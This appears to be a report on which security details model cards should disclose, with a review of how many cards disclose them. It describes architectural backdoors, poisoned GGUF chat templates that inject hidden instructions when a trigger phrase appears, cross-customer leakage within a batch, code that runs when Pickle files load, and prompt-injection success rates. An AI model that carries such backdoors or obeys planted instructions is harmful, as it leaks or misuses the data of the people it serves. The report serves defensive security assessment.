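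Evidence of such backdoors outside the laboratory is weak. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a scanner run by the company Protect AI that has flagged suspicious branches in public models, including a popular one that plays simulated football. Nobody has publicly shown that a trigger makes these branches do anything, so the survey treats them only as suspected backdoors. It recommends keeping an accurate specification of the intended design and comparing the finished model with it, which catches obvious additions but misses well-disguised ones. For an assessor, the relevant line in a model card is a link to that specification.

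A backdoor in a model's architecture can be hidden in a file that stores the graph along with the weights, or in code that comes with the model, but not in a file that holds only weights.

Some design weaknesses are accidental. To save money, a server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the model is supposed to keep them separate. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found more than 200 models on Hugging Face in which one request could influence another. The cause was dynamic quantization, which rounds numbers to save computation. The model chooses the rounding scale based on the values it is processing, and if those come from the whole batch, one customer's data affects how the model rounds another's.

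Some mixture-of-experts models have a similar flaw. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. In some designs, each expert selects a limited number of tokens from across the batch, so one customer's text can displace another's.

Earlier researchers had shown that the mixture-of-experts flaw can leak data, though inefficiently. Küchler and colleagues showed that a malicious designer could exploit the same weakness by adding a few operations that let one user read or replace the answers meant for another. They also wrote a checker that analyses the model's graph and can prove that requests do not affect each other.

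If the vendor serves several insurers from one machine, this is worth asking about. Readers would know to ask if the documentation included two short entries, one giving the expert routing method and the other stating whether the rounding scale is fixed or depends on the batch.

### The files that come with the weights

A model file can do harm before the model answers any prompts. Developers have often distributed weights in Pickle, one of the formats that can run hidden code when a file is opened. F5 Labs researchers quoted by Help Net Security say attackers have used it to hide harmful programs, and they warn that a scan by the site hosting the file does not guarantee safety. Childress and colleagues cite research showing that models saved by Google's TensorFlow software can also carry operating system commands that do not affect their predictions.

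Protect AI's scanner raised about 352,000 findings across 51,700 models on Hugging Face in its first six months. That count combines every kind of suspicious feature, so it is a poor measure of how many files were dangerous. A model card can resolve much of the uncertainty about a particular model by stating the file format and whether loading the model runs the publisher's own code. If it runs that code, the team can open the file on an isolated machine first.

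The prompt template is easier to overlook. This small piece of code joins the developer's instructions and the customer's messages into one text for the chat model, with markers to show who wrote what. Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, reported that attackers could tamper with the template in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and template into one file. When a chosen phrase appears in a message, which for the insurer could be any customer's letter, the altered template adds hidden instructions to the text the model reads. Otherwise the model behaves normally, because its weights have not changed.

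Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates*, point out that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a chat template without access to the training process or the victim's servers. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* extends the tests to 18 models and four of the programs that run them. Checking the template online may not reveal the change, because a repository can display a clean template while the downloadable file contains an altered one, according to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*. The assessor has to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the developer's, which is possible only if the developer has published the template's full text or a hash.

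The model card should also document the tokenizer. If a filter and the model it protects split text into different tokens, the filter may let through text that the model then treats as an instruction.

Compression undermines the hash check that exposes BadEngram. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4* describes a compressed copy of the model that takes up 186.4 gigabytes instead of 360. The copy stores its weights in 296,347 blocks, against 1,658 in Alibaba's release, so Alibaba's hashes are useless for checking it. An assessor can still compare any part that the compression left unchanged, if whoever did the work recorded the method. Here the uploader named the recipe and explained that the memory table keeps its original precision. Without that record, an assessor would see hundreds of thousands of differences and could not tell which ones the compression caused.

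### What a configuration file shows

People who download a model may find much of this documentation unnecessary, because the download normally includes a configuration file that describes the design. The loading software reads this file to build the network before it fills in the weights. The file gives the type of architecture, the number and size of the layers, the number of experts, the size of the vocabulary and often the compression method. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it even gives the layer where the memory sits, as the SGLang team notes. Much of this information has to be accurate, because weights of the wrong shape will not load. A configuration file led users to connect Rakuten's model with DeepSeek.

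The objection is largely right about the network design. A card that only repeats the number of layers tells a downloader nothing new, and an assessor should probably trust the file over the card where they disagree. But the configuration leaves out a good deal that matters for security:

- It does not record who last changed the weights. In the BadEngram experiment every setting stayed the same.
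- It lists the settings that the loading software expects. A fixed operation buried in custom code needs no setting, so it can be missing from the file.
- It gives names without consequences. A reader has to know already that a certain kind of expert routing can leak data between customers.
- It describes the model as the uploader packaged it. The vendor may compress the model again, replace the template or batch requests differently.

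It also contains nothing about routers, filters or tools. And the insurer never sees the file.

### Routers, filters and silent changes

A service that appears to be one model may be several. Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can use a router to send easier requests to a smaller one. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. A provider can also replace any of the models without telling anyone. In both cases, an accurate test result may not describe the model the customer gets.

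Suppose the vendor's product uses two models. Faced with a letter that contains hidden instructions, model A obeys them 1% of the time and model B 12% of the time. If the router sends a share s of these letters to B, the overall failure rate is

failure rate = (1 − s) × 1% + s × 12%

The insurer's team tests the product with 1,000 hostile letters taken from research papers. These letters are long and complicated, so the router sends 95% of them to model A, which fails on 1% of hostile letters, and the rest to model B, which fails on 12%. The expected failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 12% = 1.55%, or about 16 letters. Real hostile letters are short and plain, and 60% of them go to B. Their failure rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.6%, nearly five times the rate expected in the test.

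Testing more letters of the same kind would not help. With 1,000 letters, chance alone could put the measured rate between roughly 0.8% and 2.3%. With 100,000, the measured rate would be very close to 1.55%, which is the wrong number for the team's purpose. An attacker who noticed that short letters get weaker treatment would write only short ones, and 12% of them would succeed.

If the vendor then replaces B with a compressed copy that fails 20% of the time, the rate for real hostile letters rises to 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%, although the insurer has changed nothing and the product has the same name. The team could watch for this by running a fixed set of letters every day, but a set of 50 realistic letters would produce about four failures a day before the change and six after it, and ordinary variation easily produces a difference that large on any one day. The team would need a much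 larger set, or many days of results, to notice.

Documentation could spare the team most of this work if the vendor listed every model that may answer, described what the router bases its choice on, attached a version label to every answer, and announced changes. The team could then test A and B separately and work out the rate for its own mix of letters. Vendors have some reason to resist, because a description of the router would help the attacker with the short letters as much as it would help the insurer. A vendor that has just found a flaw also wants to replace the model at once, without first announcing the change. The version label avoids both problems because it does not reveal the routing rule and need not delay a fix.

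For closed models, customers often get less than this. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the software industry group SAFECode, argues that a signed AI bill of materials could make the components behind an online service traceable. She concedes that the bill for a closed model may contain only generic details such as the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash. A customer who never receives the file cannot use the hash, and the version is informative only if it changes whenever the model does. Outsiders can sometimes work out parts of a closed model's design by querying it, but this takes research that an insurer choosing software can hardly be expected to do.

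If the product searches a store of documents before answering, anyone who can add a document can try to plant instructions in it, so the documentation should identify the stores and who can write to them. Filters complicate tests in the same way as routers. Providers of closed models often run their own filters, while open-weight models often come as files without any. A good test result may therefore be due to the filter, in which case it will not carry over to a setting without it.

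A model's tools determine how much damage a hidden weakness can do. In Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, a change of date was enough to make an agent download and run the attacker's code with the agent's existing permissions. A list of the product's tools and permissions would show the insurer how much damage such a backdoor could do, though it would not help the insurer find one. If the model can only read a letter and return a category, the worst outcome is a misfiled letter, but if it can also open customer records or send email, the same backdoor could leak those records.

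## What a model card should disclose for a security assessment

A model card needs to answer a question only if the answer could change a decision the insurer's team has to make. The team must decide whether to accept the model, which attacks to try on it, which warnings to follow, what the model may access, and whom to call when something goes wrong. The card should also cover information needed for later decisions, since the name of a base model may not matter on the day of purchase but become urgent a year later.

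People noticed this gap before anyone proposed specific model card entries to fill it. In the short workshop paper *Green Lighting ML*, Gupta and Galinkin (2020) observed that the engineers who deploy a model often know little about how their colleagues built it, and so cannot know its likely weaknesses. They cited a survey by Microsoft researchers in which 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their machine learning systems. Gupta and Galinkin wanted security checks inside the tools developers already use, but did not list what a model card should contain.

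### Appel's tenth section

Appel supplied such a list in July 2025. She drew the five parts of her proposed section from a review of published research:

1. Risk analysis: how sensitive the data is, how widely the model will be deployed, how many people will have access and at what level, and what an attacker could gain.
2. Training and evaluation data: where the data came from, and whether the developer cleaned it of suspicious examples or trained the model on sample attacks.
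3. Model security: whether, how far and by what method the developer applied defences such as pruning (removing less useful weights), combining several models, or inspecting the model for tampering. This part also covers watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a model's maker.
4. Stealing and inference attack mitigations: defences against people who query a model in order to copy it or to learn about its training data. Examples are a limit on queries, analysis of users' behaviour, and logins.
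5. Security testing: whether anyone has tested the model, for example by attacking it with permission, and with what results.

Most of the risk analysis fails the test when the card describes a model that anyone can download. The insurer knows how many of its clerks will use the model, but the consultancy doesn't. The sensitivity of the training data is an exception. If the consultancy trained on real customers' letters, the model may repeat parts of them, and the insurer should not let outsiders query it freely. Invented letters don't carry this risk. A vendor describing its own finished product could usefully fill in much more of the risk analysis.

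A model card should name the sources of the training data, because a security team can act on news that a particular dataset is poisoned. Whether the developer cleaned the data is less useful to disclose. Learning that the data was not cleaned would matter a great deal, but a team should run all the same tests even if the developer says it was. In the subliminal learning experiments, the student model still picked up the teacher's trait from data filtered to contain only numbers.

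The list of defences under model security has the same weakness. Pruning does matter to an assessor, because a pruned file no longer matches the hashes of its base model, but Appel does not give this reason. A watermark helps a company prove that a copied model is its own. But a good watermark survives changes to the model, so finding one doesn't show that the file is unaltered.

The fourth part applies only to hosted models, because anyone who downloads the consultancy's weights can query a private copy as often as they like, regardless of any limit listed on the card.

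Security testing is the strongest of the five parts. A team that knows the results will probably give wider permissions to a model that followed hidden instructions in 2% of trials than to one that followed them in 40%. However, Appel does not specify the details that make a result usable, such as the version tested, whether filters were running, and which model the attacks were built for. She also does not mention prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) in any of the five parts, though it is probably the first thing to ask about for a model that reads strangers' letters.

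Appel also adds four questions to Gebru and colleagues' datasheet. The first asks whether the dataset's purpose puts it at greater risk of attack, as with data for financial calculations or law enforcement. Readers can usually work that out for themselves. The second asks whether the makers took measures against attacks, which they can again answer with just "yes". The third, the best of the four, asks for a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and malicious access to it. If the list shows that someone tampered with the data in March, a team can reject or retest every model trained on it since. The last asks whether the dataset will get security updates, which help whoever trains the next model but don't fix models already trained on the bad version.

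### Stated limits and reported flaws

In *Building Trust*, Red Hat engineers Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024) consider what should happen when somebody reports a flaw. They propose a field called Scope, in which the publisher lists the problems it cannot or does not intend to fix. One of their examples is "This is an LLM with no protections; prompt injections are out of scope." A company that reads this line knows that it is solely responsible for defending against hidden instructions.

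The scope stated in a model card also affects which hazard reports succeed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a safety hazard as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, and they expect publishers to close reports about anything the card excludes. A panel would settle disputes and could ask the publisher for its data. This gives everyone a reason to care about precise wording, but it also gives publishers an easy way to dismiss flaws by excluding them from the scope. A vague statement of intended use works nearly as well, because nobody can show that a model's behaviour falls outside it.

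Their other changes are a fuller record of evaluations, a governance field that explains how to contact the makers, and optional references to documents such as a bill of materials or a security audit. Outside the card, they want every publisher to accept confidential reports and to issue VEX statements, in which a supplier declares whether a known flaw affects its product. If the laboratory announced a flaw in its base model, the insurer would take the consultancy's model offline after an "affected" statement and leave it running after a "fixed" one, so this item clearly passes the test.

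A year later the same group moved most of these ideas from the model card to the system card. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) asks for data flows, model versions, safeguards and a log of hazards, in addition to the components, models and fixed problems that Red Hat expects in any system card. In its example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. The maker gives the hazard a number, tightens a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card. A clinic still running the old version would learn from the card that it has to update and which trick to test afterwards.

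Because programs can read these cards, a company could also block the release of any system whose card lacks a security contact. Red Hat has published a system card for its chatbot, Ask Red Hat. The weakest choice in the proposal is to make the inference engine, the software that runs the model, an optional entry, because a team needs the engine's name to look up its published flaws.

### NVIDIA's Safety & Security subcard

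NVIDIA's expanded model card format, Model Card++, already has a "subcard" on safety and security, along with three others on bias, explainability, and privacy. According to *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, the people NVIDIA surveyed had asked for more information about safety and security, among other things.

NVIDIA (2026) fills in seven fields under Safety & Security in its model card for Nemotron 3 Super, a language model with 120 billion weights. The fields cover the model's applications, any life-critical impact, harmful and illegal material in the training data (two fields), the licence's limits on use, access to the data and model during development, and compliance with NVIDIA's own policies. None covers attacks, security tests or the identity of the files.

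The answers hardly vary between models. On the page for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, a model a quarter of the size, they are the same except for the name of the licence. NVIDIA's statement that it gave people no more access than they needed also appears in the four-field *Safety & Security* file for a robot-control model and on the page for *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail*, a content filter. Because the statement is the same for a chatbot, a robot-control model and a content filter, it can't help anyone choose how to test them.

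The rest of the Nemotron 3 Super card is much better. Under Explainability, NVIDIA warns that the model follows instructions so readily that untrusted text may steer it, which could let an attacker run code remotely in some agent systems that lack effective controls. The link for reporting vulnerabilities is under Ethical Considerations. The start-up commands include an option that lets the loading software run code shipped with the model. The card also lists which other companies' models wrote parts of the training data, including versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. An assessor can act on all of this, but has to read beyond the section with "security" in its title to find it.

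### Who fills the card in

Gupta and Galinkin hypothesized that developers neglect documentation because it takes too much work for too little return. They proposed building automatic checks into software such as MLflow, which developers use to manage machine learning projects. Readers would then see something like the green badge on an open-source project whose tests have passed. They also wanted a risk score for each model.

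Neither a score nor a badge is a good substitute for detail. A middling score could mean that the model leaks training data or that it follows hidden instructions, and an insurer would respond to these quite differently. A badge is more useful if the card lists the tests behind it.

NVIDIA has built a generator that reads a model's repository and drafts a full model card, including the security subcard. In a standard test, it filled in 91% of fields, and 76% of the completed fields were accurate. NVIDIA then deleted the documentation from the repositories of five models and ran the tool again. It still filled in 61% of fields, but accuracy fell to 28% on a stricter measure that counts only fields someone could verify. NVIDIA reports that the tool marks gaps as "not found" and does not guess, which is hard to reconcile with these results, even allowing for the different measures. A program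 can compute a hash or list the layers in a file, but it cannot determine who supplied the training letters if nobody wrote that down.

Appel warns that whoever fills in her section may lack the information, so entries could be incomplete or even false. She cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which almost two thirds of machine learning practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had not heard of any of the common attacks the interviewers mentioned. "Unknown" should therefore be an acceptable answer in every field, as it is for provenance under CISA's rules for software.

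### Four entries the proposals treat thinly

The most important omission is the exact base model. Appel's section has no field for it. The 2025 Red Hat card lists the models inside a product with their versions, but has no explicit field for what those models were made from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It proposes a safety card for open-weight models that includes "heritage disclosure", meaning the upstream models and data that shaped a model. For security, the entry must give the base model's name, its release and the hashes of the original files, because a publisher can replace files without changing the name, and a warning may concern only one release.

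The card should next list the model's design features, each with the security test it calls for. Mitchell and colleagues' template has always asked for the type of model, and NVIDIA describes its architecture at length, but none of the proposals links a feature to a test. A specialist who reads "mixture of experts" will know to check whether one customer's text can affect another's answer, but most readers need the card to name that test.

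None of these proposals includes a separate field for identifying the weight files. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues propose that the publisher sign the card, which shows that nobody has changed it. The signature protects the weights only if the card contains their hashes.

The contact for reporting flaws is the least neglected of the four, since the original template asked for a contact address and Red Hat's engineers have thought hard about reports. But the insurer is much more likely to receive a warning than to send one. The publisher of a downloadable model, like the makers of Log4j, has no customer list, so the card should also list where the publisher will announce problems.

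### A worked example

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, publishes a customer-support model called Larkfield Support, fine-tuned from an equally invented open-weight model, Heron-8B-Chat. An online shop wants to use it to answer emails. A vague card might read:

> This model is based on a leading open-source language model and was trained on high-quality support data. We have considered adversarial attacks and put appropriate mitigations in place. The model has undergone rigorous security testing. Users should follow best practice.

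The assessor's next step is the same after every sentence, which is to write to Larkfield and ask what it means. The card gives no address. Here is a version that the shop could use:

| Entry | What Larkfield writes | What the assessor does next |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Heron-8B-Chat, release 1.3, with the hash of each original file. | Look up attacks and warnings for that release. Build new attacks against it that allow for the fine-tuning. |
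| Changes | We trained layers 25 to 32 only. The tokenizer and prompt template are Heron's. | Compare the files with Heron's and query any difference outside those layers. |
| Training data | 41,000 real conversations from two retailers. Software removed names and account numbers. We checked 500 by hand and found personal details in 6. | Test whether the model repeats customers' details. Keep the public away from it until then. |
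| Design | 32 standard attention layers, with no expert routing and no separate memory. The compressed copy uses fixed rounding scales. | Confirm this in the configuration file and code, then skip the tests that apply only to those features. |
| Files | Four weight files in a format that cannot run code, with signed hashes. | Compute the hashes before loading and reject any file that does not match. |
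| Security test | On 3 March 2026, version 2.1 without filters obeyed hidden instructions in 84 of 600 English emails. We did not test attachments or other languages. | Withhold the refund tool. Test attachments and the shop's other languages. |
| Out of scope | We do not plan to fix obedience to hidden instructions. | Add a filter and limit what the model can reach. |
| Past flaws | Version 2.0 repeated real order numbers when a user asked it to complete a receipt. We fixed this in 2.1. | Check that the product runs 2.1, then try the receipt prompt. |
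| Contact | An address for confidential reports, which we answer within three working days, and a mailing list for warnings. | Join the list and put the address in the incident plan. |

The security test's attack success rate of 84 in 600 is 14%, so a shop that receives 20 hostile emails a day should expect the model to obey nearly three of them. That may be tolerable if staff read every draft before sending it, but not if the model can issue refunds. If the result had been 1 in 600, the shop would expect about one successful attack a month and might allow small refunds. The hand check's rate of 6 in 500, or 1.2%, suggests that roughly 490 of the 41,000 conversations still contain personal details.

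The entry on design mostly lists what the model lacks, but it is one of the most useful because it saves the shop a set of tests. Larkfield leaves out query limits, a watermark and a risk score because knowing them would not change what the shop does. The shop can check the hashes and the trained layers itself, but it has to take the description of the training data largely on trust. The test result is also useful to an attacker, a risk that Appel acknowledges in her own proposal.

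### Testing whether a security section helps

Nobody has tested whether any of this makes systems safer. Appel acknowledges that her method still needs evaluation, and Gupta and Galinkin left their prototype for future work.

Appel suggests an experiment in which an organisation requires some of its employees to use the new section, and testers then launch the same attacks on systems documented with and without it. If fewer attacks succeeded against the systems documented with it, filling in the section would seem to have made developers think harder about security. She also suggests comparing how much security information the two sets of documents contain.

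The second comparison is nearly bound to favour the new section, because people who have to answer security questions will write more about security. The attack experiment is more informative, but it needs a large organisation. What counts is the number of systems, since a thousand attacks on one system still describe only one system. A standard estimate of the number needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²

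where d is the difference in attack success that the experiment should be able to detect, s is how much success rates typically vary from system to system (the standard deviation), and the two constants give the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time on ordinary systems, with s at 15 percentage points. Detecting a fall to 20% would take about 36 systems in each group. With only five in each, the rate would have to fall by about 27 points, almost to zero, before the experiment could reliably detect it.

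The organisation would also have to assign systems at random. Otherwise, managers might require the section only for their most important products, which would probably have had better protection anyway. A third group that spent the same time on ordinary security training would help show whether the section itself made the difference.

Even a well-run version would measure only the effect on the people who write the card. The insurer's team did not build the model and wants to know whether reading the card helps it find weaknesses. Testing that requires a different experiment, in which assessors examine identical products containing known flaws. Half the assessors would get a vague card and half a detailed one, and the organisers would count the flaws each group finds in a day. Removing one entry at a time would then show which entries the assessors use.

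## How much published model cards disclose

The detailed Larkfield card is a made-up example, and few real cards disclose as much. Researchers have measured the shortfall by running a program over nearly a hundred thousand models, searching 500 cards for keywords, grading 100 cards category by category, and scoring the largest companies one at a time. One study found some documented safety information for about 10% of models, and another found it for 75%. Most of this gap comes from how the researchers counted.

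### A program's count of 97,940 models

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is by far the largest count. It covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2,942,466 public Hugging Face models, about 3% of the total. Roughly 84% of the 97,940 generate text, so the results mostly describe language models.

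For each model they ran the AIBOM Generator, an open-source tool from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. The tool gathers what it can find on the model's page and in its files, writes it out as a bill of materials, and scores the result. Each of five categories earns

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

and the tool adds up the five scores and then applies a penalty. A model loses 10% if two or three fields that the tool treats as critical are missing, or 20% if four or more are. It loses a further 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

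The average score was 54.31 out of 100. Half the models scored between 50.9 and 58.1, and none scored above 68.7.

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata, such as supplier and purpose | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model-card documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
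| Links to a paper, source code and so on | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.00 |

A 5% penalty on 57.0 gives about 54.2, very close to the reported average, so apparently almost every model lost the 5% and few lost more.

The category with the largest weight, model-card documentation, is also the emptiest. The counts for single fields show what the tool did and did not find:

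| Field | Models | Share of 97,940 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Type of tokenizer | 60,382 | 61.7% |
| Size of vocabulary | 57,785 | 59.0% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Description that is more than a placeholder | 211 | 0.2% |
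| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

The tokenizer and vocabulary entries are settings from the files that accompany a model, so they are weak evidence of how carefully anyone wrote the card. The table omits the base model because Erfan and colleagues collected that information in their snapshot but didn't report it. The insurer therefore can't learn from the largest study of model documentation how often a consultancy like its supplier names the model it started from.

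### How far to trust the count

The average score of 54 out of 100 greatly overstates how well models are documented. Every model starts with 20 points for four required fields that describe the bill of materials and that the tool fills in itself: the name of the bill-of-materials format, the format's version, a serial number and the document's own version. Practically every model also gets 8 points for a supplier and a purpose, 14.3 for its name, type and similar details, and 5 for links to its own page and download location. Practically every model therefore has 47.3 points before the tool counts anything an assessor would call documentation.

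The worst result in each category gives a total of 49.1 points, and the 5% penalty reduces that to 46.6, exactly the lowest score Erfan and colleagues report. In practice the scale starts at about 47, and the average model scores less than 8 points above that.

The tool also seems to miss much of what people write. It found intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics in none of the 97,940 models, although Mitchell and colleagues' template has asked for all three since 2018. It is very unlikely that nobody filled them in. A likely reason for the gap is that section names vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names in a set of model documents that included 100 Hugging Face cards, and usage information appeared under 97 of them. A program that looks for a few fixed labels would miss most of these.

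Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear. They checked 100 results by hand by comparing their own records with the tool's score reports. This would catch copying errors but not a limitations section that the tool had missed, so the extent of such omissions is unknown.

Errors probably also make some disclosure counts too high. Among models with a named dataset and a linked paper, 37% of those with a licence have an entry for technical limitations, compared with 84% of those without a licence. People who don't state a licence are unlikely to be twice as careful about limitations. A shared template that puts the same heading on many models would better explain the difference, though the study does not investigate this.

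High scores are no more reassuring than low ones. The 269 models with the maximum score were mostly well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, along with compressed copies uploaded by other people. Many were in GGUF, the format in which Pillar Security found that an attacker could hide instructions in the prompt template. The tool gives credit for links and licence details, which uploaders can easily copy from the original.

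The figures for licences and datasets are probably the most reliable, because Hugging Face cards have a structured header for these details that a program can read without interpreting prose. Some cards will name their data only in the text, so the 39% figure for datasets is best taken as a minimum. The figures for limitations and safety are much rougher.

### The most popular cards

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 425 stated a licence, and 376 (75.2%) had what they call safety-specific fields. Only 106 had an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

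The 75.2% is almost certainly too high as a measure of useful safety information. Chae and colleagues searched for safety material using keywords from a NIST document on the risks of generative AI, and some of the keywords are very broad. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, so a card that mentioned a model's "multilingual capabilities" would score under both headings. These were the two most common categories, with 288 and 256 models. Chae and colleagues also complain that safety sections often consist of a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without stating what anyone tested or when the safeguards fail.

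Mamirov and colleagues graded their 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 categories, marking each as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements each appeared in more than 90% of the cards. About 65% had some information on safety evaluation and about 60% listed uses to avoid, but cards that mentioned safety rarely described it in depth.

The three estimates of the share of model cards with safety information are roughly 10%, 65% and 75%. The lowest comes from a tool that misses prose, applied to models with as few as 101 downloads. The highest comes from a keyword search of the most popular models, which could count a card for a single loosely related word. These estimates suggest that most cards for popular models mention safety somewhere, but that far fewer give a test result a security team could act on. No study has counted how many give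 such a result.

Among the 500 models, download counts explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety and governance terms a card contained. The developer mattered far more. Meta's and Google's cards used many such terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19% of the sample, used few. Because all 500 models are very popular, this sample can't be used to tell whether popular models are better documented than obscure ones.

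Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards by Liang and colleagues as evidence that the cards were notably poor at describing limitations and evaluation.

They propose the safety card mentioned in the previous section as a remedy. It puts a model's ancestry ahead of its benchmark results. The developer would name the base model and state whether it merged models and by what method. The developer would also name any other model whose outputs it used as training data or to grade answers, even if it copied no weights from that model. The card then gives results from tests with direct harmful requests, role-play and jailbreaks. It ends with a notice that anyone who fine-tunes the model should run the tests again, because the old results apply only to the original release.

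Chae and colleagues anticipate the objection that long mandatory disclosures rarely help the people who receive them. They reply that readers of model cards are more technically capable than shoppers reading a food label. That is a reasonable answer about readers, but it does less to explain why developers who now leave the limitations section empty would fill in several pages of boxes. They suggest that hosting sites could reward good documentation with badges or better placement, which seems more likely to work than the template alone.

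### Architecture without origins

Cards for open-weight models usually describe the network's design but often leave out where the model came from and what can go wrong with it. Developers have little reason to withhold the design, because anyone who downloads the model can read it in the configuration file. Listing the training data takes work and may invite a copyright claim, and publishing a failed safety test can put customers off.

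For the architecture counts, Mamirov and colleagues recorded only whether a card had substantive information about architecture. They did not check whether it mentioned particular features that call for their own security tests, such as a separate memory or the way a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens.

There is less evidence on disclosure of provenance than of architecture, and it covers only data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the "data recipe" that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its data and training code, so publishing them is possible.

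Some cards omit risks because nobody tested for them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND paper, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and overlook risks that arise when anyone can download the weights. They propose four approaches designed for open-weight models. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none. A better card template would not fix this, because developers can't report results from tests they never ran.

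### Closed models from large companies

The main source on disclosure for closed models is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading model. Two researchers answered each question separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The Brazilian magazine Exame still reported these as the index's current results in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

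Five of the 13 companies described their model's architecture in detail: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM and Meta. According to the scores by topic, these are also the only five that release their weights. The same five, along with Anthropic and the business AI company Writer, named the models theirs derived from. The other six, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero on all four questions about the model itself.

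The table shows the share of points that eight of the companies earned on five topics. "Reporting flaws" covers seven questions, including ones on rewards for finding bugs, a process for reporting vulnerabilities, and public reports of security incidents.

| Company and model | Weights | The model itself | Contents of training data | Risks | Safeguards | Reporting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
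| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 75% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 75% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

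Anthropic and OpenAI explain what their models might do wrong and what they have done about it, but disclose little or nothing about how the models are built. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta do roughly the opposite. If the insurer's vendor used OpenAI's model, the security team could read about tests for dangerous behaviour but would have to treat the design as unknown. With Alibaba's model, the team would know the design but have almost no account of the risks. The zeros in the last column are a particular problem for anyone using a model derived from Qwen or DeepSeek, because they suggest that the original developer offers outsiders no clear way to report a flaw.

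IBM discloses nearly everything and still sells models, though its results distort the averages. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's own web page, reports that the five open-weight developers outscore the eight closed ones on every group of questions. Yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Whether a company releases its weights is therefore a decent predictor of whether it will describe the architecture, but not of what else it will disclose.

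The index measures companies more than model cards. Seven of the 13 companies filled in a report for the researchers, who searched public documents for the other six. All 13 could then dispute their scores, which rose by an average of 9.7 points during this stage. Some of the credited information may therefore appear in the index's reports but not in the model card a customer would read. Wan and colleagues conclude that model cards and technical reports generally lack essential information about the model itself.

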